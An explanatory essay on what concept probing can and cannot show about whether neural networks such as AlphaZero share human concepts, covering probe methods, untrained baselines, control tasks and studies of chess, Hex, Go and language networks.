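# Why concept probing alone cannot show whether a neural network shares human concepts or has alien ones

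## What do "convergent" and "alien" mean, and what does a probe measure?

Concept probing is a method for finding human ideas inside a neural network. A researcher picks an idea that people already have, such as "the king is safe" in chess, and trains a small model, the probe, to predict it from the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Much of the interest in probing comes from programs that outplay people. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess only through games against itself, and it plays better than any human when its network is combined with a search through future moves. Nobody taught it about king safety or passed pawns, so it either learned the features that grandmasters talk about through self-play or wins using something else.

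A representation is *convergent* if the network has learned the concepts human experts use. It is *alien* if the network relies on distinctions that experts do not make and cannot readily state in their own terms. Each term can stand for several different claims, and a probe provides evidence for or against only one of them.

### Activations, concepts and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces are its *activations*, and the whole list is its *representation* of the input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that takes in a stack of eight-by-eight grids encoding the current position and the seven before it. Each of its twenty main layers produces 16,384 activations. Two other parts of the network use the last main layer's activations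 to compute a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result.

McGrath and colleagues use *concept* to mean a function that assigns a number to each input. "Has the bishop pair" gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 if not. Mobility scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote these formulas by hand. So "king safety" in these experiments means what Stockfish's code computes, which McGrath and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as any particular grandmaster's judgment.

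A linear probe predicts the concept with a weighted sum:

prediction = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the errors small on a large set of positions (about 100,000 in the AlphaZero work) and does not change the network. For a yes-or-no concept, a function then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a layer has only three activations, z = (2, 0, 1), and the probe has w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The function converts this to about 0.82, so the probe's output means "probably has the bishop pair".

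Researchers then score the probe on positions it did not train on. For concepts with a range of values, the usual score is r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Suppose four test positions have true mobility scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 3, would give 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so r² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0.

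For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues scored probes by their accuracy above chance. They balanced the data so that half the positions had the concept, and rescaled accuracy to 2 × accuracy − 1. A probe that gets 80 of 100 positions right scores 0.6, and coin-flipping scores 0 on average. Without balancing, if only 10 positions in 100 had the bishop pair, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 90 times.

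A linear probe is deliberately weak, so a high score means that a weighted sum of a layer's activations is enough to recover the concept. This matters because the network's later layers also start from weighted sums. The score is not a simple measure of chess knowledge, since the board already contains everything needed to compute each of these concepts, and no layer can add information that was not in the input. A layer can, however, rearrange that information so that a weak probe can recover it. It is less clear how high a score must be before the concept counts as present, and McGrath and colleagues say that no point between 0 and 1 settles this.

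### Four things that "the network has the concept" can mean

Someone who reports that a chess network has the concept of king safety could be making any of these claims:

- The concept can be read out. A probe predicts its value from the activations.
- The network uses the concept. Changing the part of the activations that carries it changes the network's moves in the way one would expect.
- Human concepts account for most of what the network does. Someone who knew only the values of king safety, mobility and the rest could reproduce most of its moves or evaluations.
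- The network's own units of representation match the expert's. Where a player has one idea, the network has one component that stands for it, and the two divide up positions along the same lines.

The last claim relies on a distinction between content and vehicle, which the essay *What the hell is a representation anyway* borrows from the philosophy of mind. A representation's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is what carries that content, such as a single activation or a weighted combination of many. A probe can recover the right content without finding a vehicle that the network itself uses as a unit.

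A toy network is enough to separate all four. Let p be 1 when the player has the bishop pair, and let q be 1 when the position shows some pattern that no chess player has ever named, with p and q statistically unrelated. One layer of the network produces two activations, z₁ = p + q and z₂ = q, and everything after that layer chooses a move from z₂ alone. A probe with weights 1 and −1 computes z₁ − z₂ = p, so it scores 1 for the bishop pair. Yet erasing p from the layer would not change any move, knowing p would not help predict the moves, and neither activation represents the bishop pair by itself. The probe gets a perfect score for a human concept even though the network chooses every move using an alien one.

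Researchers who work on real networks already distinguish between information that can be read out and information the network uses. In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, it comes in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. A rat in a maze might have an easily readable record of the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find food. The signal leaving the retina contains useful information about the identity of the object in view, but in a format that needs much more processing before it is usable. A linear probe tests for information in a usable format. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can be both useful and usable and still play no part in behaviour. *Understanding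 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same point about artificial networks, where a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

A higher score also does not mean that a concept matters more. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec2, a network that processes recorded speech. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, with all classes weighted equally. Shen and colleagues argue that these scores do not definitively show that the network mostly represents voices, because they do not measure each feature's contribution to the representation on a common scale. They propose using regression to predict activations from human-labelled features instead, and measuring how much worse the prediction gets when one set of features is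 left out. This puts the features on a common scale, but it is still observational and cannot show what the network uses.

Even a common scale can mislead about behaviour. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned two yes-or-no tasks, one easy and one hard, and got both right on every new example. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%, even though the output depended equally on both. So human concepts could account for most of a network's activity without accounting for most of its behaviour, or the other way round. For a chess program, behaviour seems the better thing to measure, since we want to explain how it wins.

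### What machines represent and what people represent

A common way to picture the wider question is as two overlapping sets, M for what the machine represents and H for what humans represent. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) labels the shared region M∩H, what only humans know H−M, and what only machines know M−H. Its example of M−H is move 37, a strong move that surprised both the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators in the second game of his 2016 match against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

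Researchers can probe only for concepts in H, because someone has to specify the concept before training the probe. A success is some evidence that the concept is in M∩H, and a failure is weaker evidence that it is in H−M. Neither result gives evidence about M−H. A thousand successful probes would show that the overlap is large in absolute terms, but not whether it makes up most of M or a small fraction of it.

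The borders of the sets are also blurrier than the picture suggests. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would differ between humans and machines on careful inspection. If we treat concepts as functions, a human concept and a machine concept can agree on 95 positions out of 100 and differ on the other five, which may be the ones that decide games.

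"Convergent or alien" also leaves out concepts that are in M−H today but that people could learn. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone of things that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts in that zone and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. If such teaching works, H grows and the concept stops being alien. "Alien" therefore describes a relation between a network and a particular group of people at a particular time.

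### Agreement between networks is a different matter

People often cite evidence that separately trained networks resemble one another when arguing about whether networks resemble people. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network handles images and another text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that much of this apparent trend came from how similarity was measured. Many similarity scores rise with the number of activations in a layer, even if the two representations are unrelated. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers also inflates the scores of deep networks, because they have more pairs.

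To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between two networks, recomputed the score each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. The convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Networks still matched in their neighbours, meaning which inputs lie closest to which, but not in how far apart the inputs lie. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

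Agreement between networks does not establish agreement with people, since two chess networks could agree perfectly on a distinction that no person has ever drawn. In vision, the two kinds of agreement seem to go together. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that, across 162 models, those with more widely shared dimensions also predict human judgments better (a correlation of 0.76). But people and vision models see pictures of the same everyday objects, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests that similar tasks and data may explain why networks resemble brains. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems already contradict strong claims of universality. A network that learned chess from self-play follows the same rules as human players but did not learn from their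 games or teachers, so the vision result should carry over only weakly to chess.

### Why some expect convergence and others divergence

The best-known argument for convergence is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. Its first claim is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. The second is that these compact summaries are the concepts humans use in everyday thought. The third is that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same summaries. The standard example is a gas in a box, whose effect on its surroundings can be predicted from its temperature, pressure and volume without knowing where each molecule is. If different networks converged with each other but not with people, the second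 claim would be false, though the third could still be true.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of this into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, and each agent's variable accounts for everything that separate parts of the observations have in common (mediation). Then the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever such variable the second uses, exactly when the first agent's variable can also be worked out from each part alone (redundancy). The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, since any large chunk of the gas reveals it and the chunks are otherwise independent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this result a first answer to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. The guarantee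 is hard to apply to superhuman chess because it covers only what both agents predict alike, and a network that is stronger than every human is most interesting where its predictions differ from theirs.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that convergence is the default. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, networks appear to contain representations of human concepts, and different networks seem to share internal structure. The argument from babies is good, but it concerns humans. Evidence that networks represent human concepts often comes from probes and similar tools, so it cannot settle what a probe score means. The case for shared structure relies partly on findings by Huh and colleagues that the shuffling test has since narrowed.

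Critics doubt that there is one natural set of concepts to converge on. One commenter on Wentworth's post separates the claim that useful abstractions exist from the much stronger claim that they are unique. Another describes how Western anthropologists and traditional Polynesian navigators struggled to understand each other's spatial concepts. Wentworth replies that minds may use different abstractions, depending on their needs and experience, but choose them from a roughly discrete menu. This makes the hypothesis harder to test. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. If only one of them acquired the concept "blue", few people would count that against the hypothesis, because the cameras explain the difference. But any mismatch might be explained in a similar way, and Wentworth says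 he is not sure exactly which systems his claim covers.

Others expect machine and human concepts to diverge as capability grows. *\[ASoT\] Some thoughts on human abstractions* predicts that the most capable models will diverge furthest, and suggests that a model might keep human concepts only to predict humans, a reason that doesn't apply to AlphaZero. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that everyday concepts should survive, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. It considers theoretical concepts and those invented for a special purpose, such as chess, much less constrained. Hewitt and colleagues consider the view that scale will close the gap by itself. They reply that this may have seemed true while machines were catching up with people, but that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap. Finding shared concepts in a system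 of roughly human ability would therefore fit the expectations of both those who predict convergence and those who predict divergence. Their forecasts differ for systems above that level, which chess engines passed decades ago.

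## What did probing find inside AlphaZero?

The best evidence from probes that a superhuman network shares human concepts comes from McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, and much of its force comes from the fact that AlphaZero did not learn from human games. Researchers had already found signs of human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but classifiers train on categories that people chose and language models on text that people wrote, so these networks might have copied the concepts from their training data. AlphaZero learned through self-play to predict which moves its own search would favour and who would win, and nothing rewarded it for resembling a human player. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a more recent chess network, calls AlphaZero an ideal independent test for this reason.

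People did invent the game, though, and some chess concepts follow almost directly from its rules. The rules define check, for example, and any strong program has to account for it. Stockfish's king safety score, by contrast, combines several judgments that programmers found useful. Finding king safety in the network would therefore be better evidence of convergence than finding check.

### How the study worked

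McGrath and colleagues used 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves. Many of the concepts they wrote describe specific patterns, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen or has a pawn pinned to the king. Code calculates the value of every concept, so nobody had to label positions by hand.

The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of recorded games. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew separate positions for training and testing, with 30,000 in each test set. Balancing the data for rare yes-or-no concepts left as few as about 50,000 training positions, half the usual number. The researchers fed the positions to the network alone, without the search that AlphaZero uses when it plays.

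The probes were linear, and also *sparse*, meaning that most of their weights were pushed to zero. Training a sparse probe means choosing weights that minimise

average of (prediction − concept value)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so training keeps only the weights that reduce the probe's errors by more than they add to the penalty. Without this term, a probe with 16,384 activations as inputs could fit accidental patterns in its training positions. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose the value that worked best on positions held back from training.

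The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each depth in the network, and repeated this at many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during its million training steps). With 209 concepts and 21 depths (the raw input and the twenty blocks), they trained more than 4,000 probes per checkpoint. They then plotted each concept's probe scores against depth and training time. They call this a what–when–where plot because it shows which concept becomes readable, when in training, and where in the network.

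The plots include two controls. At depth zero, the probe gets only the raw input, so its score shows how easy the concept is to read before the network has done anything. The input has a separate grid for each type of piece, marking the squares those pieces occupy. A probe can calculate the difference in pawns from these grids by giving each of the player's pawns a weight of 1 and each of the opponent's −1. It can't detect check this way, because a rook gives check only if it is in line with the king and nothing stands between them, and a weighted sum of separate squares can't express that condition.

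At training step zero, the probe gets the activations of a network with random weights. This control is needed because running a position through many random calculations can make some concepts easier to read. For a third control, the researchers replaced concept values with random labels. Those probes scored zero everywhere, as they should if the scoring method does not give high scores when there is no concept to find.

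### What became readable, and when

Stockfish's total score is its overall evaluation of a position before it searches ahead. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe on AlphaZero's activations after ten blocks predicted this score with an r² above 0.75. That is a fairly close match to a formula that people wrote and refined by hand, and that AlphaZero had no access to.

For many other concepts, scores stayed low throughout the network until around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training, and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores climbed over roughly the first ten blocks and then levelled off, though some fell again in later layers. The exception was one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, for which accuracy kept rising through the whole network. Recognising such a threat requires looking one move ahead, so McGrath and colleagues suggest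 that the network does a small amount of planning even without its search.

Some concepts did not fit the pattern, either because they were unreadable at every depth and checkpoint or because they were trivially readable from the input. This variety makes the positive results more believable, because we would have learned little about AlphaZero from a method that found every concept everywhere.

A comparison of games between different training checkpoints gave similar results. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, examined these games before he had seen the other findings. The network at 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the version at 16,000. Kramnik thought the weaker version valued pieces only crudely, especially in complicated positions, while the stronger one valued them well. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps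 was in king safety. This evidence is useful because it comes from play and doesn't depend on probes. But it is one expert's reading of games between a few versions, and a player trained in human concepts will naturally describe improvement in those terms.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a network trained from a different random start and got similar curves, but networks from separate training runs still differed in some ways. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two third moves that experts consider about equally good. Two of four fully trained networks gave one of these moves a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other move a probability nearly as high. Since neither move seems to be better, this difference probably doesn't reflect different levels of understanding, but it does show that strong networks can have different preferences.

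AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of humans. Early in training, it played all twenty legal first moves about equally often, then gradually narrowed them down. The earliest recorded human games overwhelmingly begin by moving the king's pawn two squares, and first moves become more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues are unsure why the two histories differ. One possible reason is that the human record mostly contains games by relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's includes games from early in its training.

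### Why a rise during training is evidence of learning

The argument for convergence depends more on how scores change than on their final values. Layers can only transform information already in the input, so a higher score means that the network has made the concept easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues connect this to *predictive V-information*, a measure of how much an observer with limited abilities can learn from data. If the observer can use only weighted sums, this quantity is proportional to the r² of the best linear probe. A rising score can then be read as the network making more of the concept available to such an observer.

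The controls help explain why a probe scores well on the trained network. Suppose a probe for some concept scores 0.3 on the raw input, 0.35 on the tenth block of an untrained network and 0.8 on the same block after training. The concept was partly readable from the input, and the untrained network's random calculations helped slightly. The remaining rise of 0.45 must come from training. Since AlphaZero trained only on its own games, the concept became easier to read through learning to win at chess, not through imitating people.

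This is a good argument, much better than pointing to a high score on a trained network. It shows that self-play made the concept's values more readable, but the network might have learned either the concept itself or something else from which a weighted sum can approximate it. The rise of so many scores at about the same time is consistent with either explanation. AlphaZero may have acquired a whole family of human concepts in a short period, or it may have found one generally better way of encoding positions, which made many human formulas readable together as a side effect.

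### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They have no threshold at which a concept counts as represented, and they warn that a probe can pick up a confounder, a different quantity that tends to rise and fall with the concept. They also say that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. Some concept-based methods do study causes, but they require assumptions about how the concepts influence one another inside the network, and the researchers did not want to make assumptions that might be wrong.

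Even a network that understands a position as a grandmaster does may not match Stockfish's evaluation perfectly. Stockfish's programmers designed its evaluation function to work with Stockfish's own search, which looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged. The function can therefore leave out the likely result of an exchange. AlphaZero's search works differently, so its network has more reason to take that result into account, and the probe's largest errors do cluster in positions where pieces are being exchanged.

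The choice of test positions also matters. They all came from recorded games, whereas AlphaZero trained on positions from its own games. A concept could be easy to read in the positions that people usually reach and harder to read in the unusual ones that a much stronger player steers towards. An alien concept would be most likely to show up in those unusual positions.

### Do the results hold for other chess networks?

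DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company could repeat the study on the same network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2024), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that trains strong chess networks through self-play and publishes them. They chose a network with nearly the same design as AlphaZero's and probed it for eight concepts at twelve checkpoints, with random labels as a control. The curves closely resembled those published for AlphaZero. During training, the network first clearly represented whether the player to move was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Concepts about pawns were more readable in earlier layers.

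The replication makes it unlikely that the original curves were a quirk of one network or of DeepMind's code. But all eight concepts it tested are yes-or-no facts about the board, such as whether a player has two pawns on the same file. It did not include Stockfish's scores for king safety or mobility, which would have been a more interesting test of convergence.

More recent work on open chess networks mostly addresses different questions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a newer Leela network with fifteen layers and a different architecture. They passed the activations after each layer through the part of the network that chooses moves, to see what it would have played if the remaining layers had contributed nothing. They also measured which of Stockfish 8's concepts each layer's preferred moves favoured. They did not train probes to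 predict those concepts, so this was not a replication.

Their results still bear on the plateau in AlphaZero's curves. Playing the moves read out after the twelfth layer gave an Elo rating of 1,117, roughly the level of a casual player, while the full network reached 2,268. Most of the improvement came in the last three layers. If AlphaZero's network is similar, most human concepts become readable well before the network has computed its best moves. McGrath and colleagues had suggested that AlphaZero's later blocks either select moves or compute features missing from their list. The comparison is loose because the two networks differ in design. Also, the move-choosing part is built to take the final layer's activations, so applying it to earlier layers may make them look weaker than they are.

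### Hex and Go

Researchers ran similar studies on two other board games at about the same time, and each fills a gap in the chess work. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells and try to build a chain across the board. They used a program that another researcher had trained with AlphaZero's method on a nine-by-nine board. They tested for nine concepts, all patterns taught to human players. In a *bridge*, for example, two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

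Lovering and colleagues used a different control. They rearranged all the cells of each board, in the same way every time, and trained a second probe on the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The score was the difference in accuracy between the two probes. By this measure, the network represented most of the concepts well. Two patterns near the edge of the board were easy for the probes to detect but scored low, perhaps because they occur in so few arrangements that even a scrambled version is easy to recognise.

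The researchers also tested whether the program used the concepts. For each winning pattern, they built 100 boards on which the program would win if it made the moves the pattern calls for and lose if it did not. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win. It did worse on *dead cells*, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. The fully trained program still wasted moves on these cells in about a quarter of the tests, and probes for this concept also scored lower. Wasting a move does not change the result if the game is already decided, so a concept that people find useful may have been of little use to the program.

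During training, play began to improve before probe accuracy did. According to Lovering and colleagues, the search found the winning moves first, and the network learned the pattern later as it was trained to predict the search. The complete program may therefore be able to act on a concept before a probe can find it in the network.

Behavioural tests give better evidence than any probe of whether a network uses a concept. But as Lovering and colleagues point out, in every one of their tests of a winning pattern the opponent was about to complete a chain, so a program could pass by following the general rule "block the chain". AlphaZero's results did vary somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the patterns mattered. The researchers did not show that a mistake in representing a pattern leads to a mistake in playing it.

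For Go, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their concepts from more than 458,000 comments that volunteer reviewers wrote on 9,524 full-sized games. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether the comment on a position contained one of 30 Go terms. This avoids relying on a programmer's formula, but the labels are noisy because reviewers often leave out what is obvious and sometimes discuss things that never happened on the board.

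Tomlin and colleagues compared a network trained to imitate 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen position whose comment includes the term above one whose comment does not, so guessing would score 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a piece near the corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Atari", a threat to capture, scored 0.69 in the imitating network and 0.73 in the self-play one. "Force" scored only 0.58 in both, probably because the word also has ordinary meanings. Go terms were easier to predict than control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitating network than from an untrained copy.

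Across all the words, scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97. Some words are easier than others to predict from any reasonable description of the board, and that alone would make the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so the correlation doesn't establish that self-play leads to the same concepts as imitation. Another reason for caution is that the control word "opponents", which names no pattern on the board, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues think such words are predictable because they tend to appear alongside particular Go concepts.

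### Which sense of sharing a concept does this reach?

The probing results support the claim that many human concepts can be read out of AlphaZero, at least approximately, and that self-play made them easier to read out. Being able to read out a concept is the weakest of the four things that "the network has the concept" can mean.

Probing does not show that AlphaZero uses the concepts it detects. Probes can read Stockfish's score for material imbalance from the early blocks, yet that score gets almost no weight when McGrath and colleagues predict AlphaZero's evaluation from six Stockfish concepts. Kramnik's observations and the Hex tests make it plausible that self-taught programs use some human concepts, but neither links a program's moves to the activations that a probe reads. A recent result suggests that the strength of a network's play can change greatly with little change in what probes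 can read. The network Maia-2 predicts human players' moves at a chosen skill level. *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports that probes for 172 chess concepts were about equally accurate whether Maia-2 was imitating players rated below 1,100 or above 2,000.

The probe scores also don't show how much of AlphaZero's play human concepts explain. Each score measures how well the network's activations predict one concept. Measuring how much of the play is explained would require predicting AlphaZero's moves or evaluations from the concepts.

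Probe scores also don't show whether the network divides up positions as an expert does. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to find the network's own units by factorising its activations, but could not explain most of the factors in the later layers.

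## Why do probes succeed on untrained networks?

Probes often score well on untrained networks, which is why McGrath and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of AlphaZero. Probes succeed on such networks because the input already contains the concept, random layers transform the input in many ways at once, and the probe is trained to find the transformations that help it predict the concept.

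### How random weights make a concept readable

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The *data processing inequality* is a theorem stating that processing an input can lose information but never add any:

I(concept; activations) ≤ I(concept; input)

If half of all positions have the bishop pair, someone who has not seen the board has one bit of uncertainty about whether a position has it, and seeing the board removes that uncertainty. The activations can therefore carry at most one bit about the bishop pair. They carry the whole bit if positions with the bishop pair never produce the same activations as positions without it.

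Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this theorem to BERT, a language network, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They proved that if different sentences give different activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. This condition doesn't depend on training, because even activations drawn at random would almost never coincide. An untrained network can therefore easily keep all the information in its input.

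That explains why the concept is still there, but not why a weak probe can read it. Consider an input of two bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The concept is "exactly one of them is 1". A linear probe on a and b fails because the concept is true half the time whether a is 0 or 1, and the same goes for b. The probe does best by setting both weights to zero and always predicting 0.5, which gives r² = 0.

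Now pass the bits through a layer with a single unit whose weights came from a random draw:

h = max(0, 0.7a + 0.9b − 0.8)

The layer also has a skip connection, which copies its input to its output, so the probe receives a, b and h. Training the probe gives

prediction = a + 1.286b − 2.857h

where the exact weights are 9/7 and 20/7.

| a | b | Concept | h | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
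| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.286 − 0.286 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.286 − 2.286 = 0 |

The probe is now perfect, with r² = 1, although the network learned nothing. The only learned numbers are the probe's own weights.

The particular random weights hardly matter. The concept equals a + b − 2ab, so a probe on the raw bits lacks only the product ab. Apart from rare coincidences, any random unit that is positive for some of the four inputs and zero for the rest supplies this product, mixed with amounts of a and b that the probe can cancel. A unit that is positive for all four inputs, or for none, does not help, but a layer with hundreds of random units will almost certainly contain a useful one.

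A concept that depends jointly on twenty bits may need an enormous number of random units, because twenty bits have about a million possible combinations, whereas two bits have only four. So we should expect probes on untrained networks to do well on some concepts and badly on others, which is why each concept needs its own baseline.

### Early results from language networks

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) documented the effect in networks that process sentences. They wrote ten tests of what a sentence's activations reveal, each with 100,000 sentences for training the probe and 10,000 for testing it, and compared trained networks with copies that had random weights. The table gives some results for their best design, with random weights and after training to translate English into German. This design reads each sentence in both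 directions and keeps the largest value that each unit reaches.

| What the probe predicts | Always guessing the commonest answer (%) | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Main phrases of the sentence, in order | 5.0 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Whether someone has swapped in an odd word | 50.0 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
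| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 88.8 | 56.0 |

Both networks were untrained except for their word vectors, lists of numbers representing each word, which had already been trained on other text. Those vectors carry a lot of information about tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence. Probing the average of the word vectors gave 89.1% accuracy for tense, so the random layers added almost nothing.

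Random layers did help the probe detect swapped words. Its accuracy was 54.2% with averaged word vectors alone and 73.3% with random layers on top. Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement, but the errors suggest that the probe had not found anything like the human sense of what sounds odd, which it was supposed to detect. People accepted 62% of the sentences as intact, while the probe labelled 83% as altered. For example, it correctly flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you", in which "reunite" had replaced "undermine", but people found nothing wrong with the sentence.

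The untrained score also depended on the network's architecture. On the same test, without training, a network that kept only its final state scored 51.1%, and one built from convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, scored 61.4%. An untrained baseline is therefore informative only if it has the same architecture as the trained network.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used small neural networks as probes to label each word in about 50,000 newspaper sentences, either with one of 45 parts of speech or with one of 1,327 finer tags describing how the word combines with others. Probes on untrained networks scored within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained network for parts of speech, and within 8 for the finer tags.

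When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, accuracy on parts of speech fell from about 97% to 95% for the best trained network, and from about 94% to below 80% for the untrained ones. Simply giving each word its most common tag, without using the network, scored 81.8%. They suspected that, with plenty of data, the probes on untrained networks were recovering the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the probes were more accurate on untrained networks than on any trained one.

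Training had made some information harder to read, as it did for word content in the table above. An untrained network mixes everything together without favouring anything, while a trained one can lose details its task does not need. The untrained baseline is therefore hard to beat for simple properties of the input, and probably easier to beat for abstract concepts.

The same problem appears in recent work outside language. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found that simple baselines, including untrained networks, matched state-of-the-art microscopy models in a considerable share of their evaluations. Probes on random networks also did far better than a naive classifier on data from nuclear physics detectors, according to *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026). Training helped one architecture much more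 than another, whose random version was already good.

Untrained networks do worse when no probe is trained on their activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features directly in the activations of three recent language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the untrained versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained versions' above-chance scores to random layers keeping similar inputs similar.

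### Control tasks

An untrained baseline measures what the network's training contributed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead tested how much the probe could do by itself. For each task, they made a *control task* with the same set of answers but meaningless labels. In the part-of-speech version, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "cat" got the verb tag, every "cat" in the data counted as a verb. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

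*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang computed it for ELMo, a language network with two main layers. On the first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The bigger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags, and it could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words.

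Control tasks can also separate networks with nearly equal scores. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Individual words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on something else, which Hewitt and Liang take to be grammar. The 0.3-point difference in accuracy alone would suggest that training had taught that layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

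This works because words recur. If every example got its own random label, as in AlphaZero's random-label control, no probe could beat chance on new examples. That control can reveal a faulty scoring method, but not how much a probe can memorise. A useful control task randomises the labels while preserving whatever pattern the probe might exploit, so the researcher has to guess what that pattern is. Lovering and colleagues used scrambled boards for this purpose in Hex.

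*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to probes that predict which of a language model's intermediate states can be used to recover a correct answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting a state's position in the sequence. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffling control. For chess, a control might give each pawn formation a random label to test whether a probe for king safety could be memorising formations.

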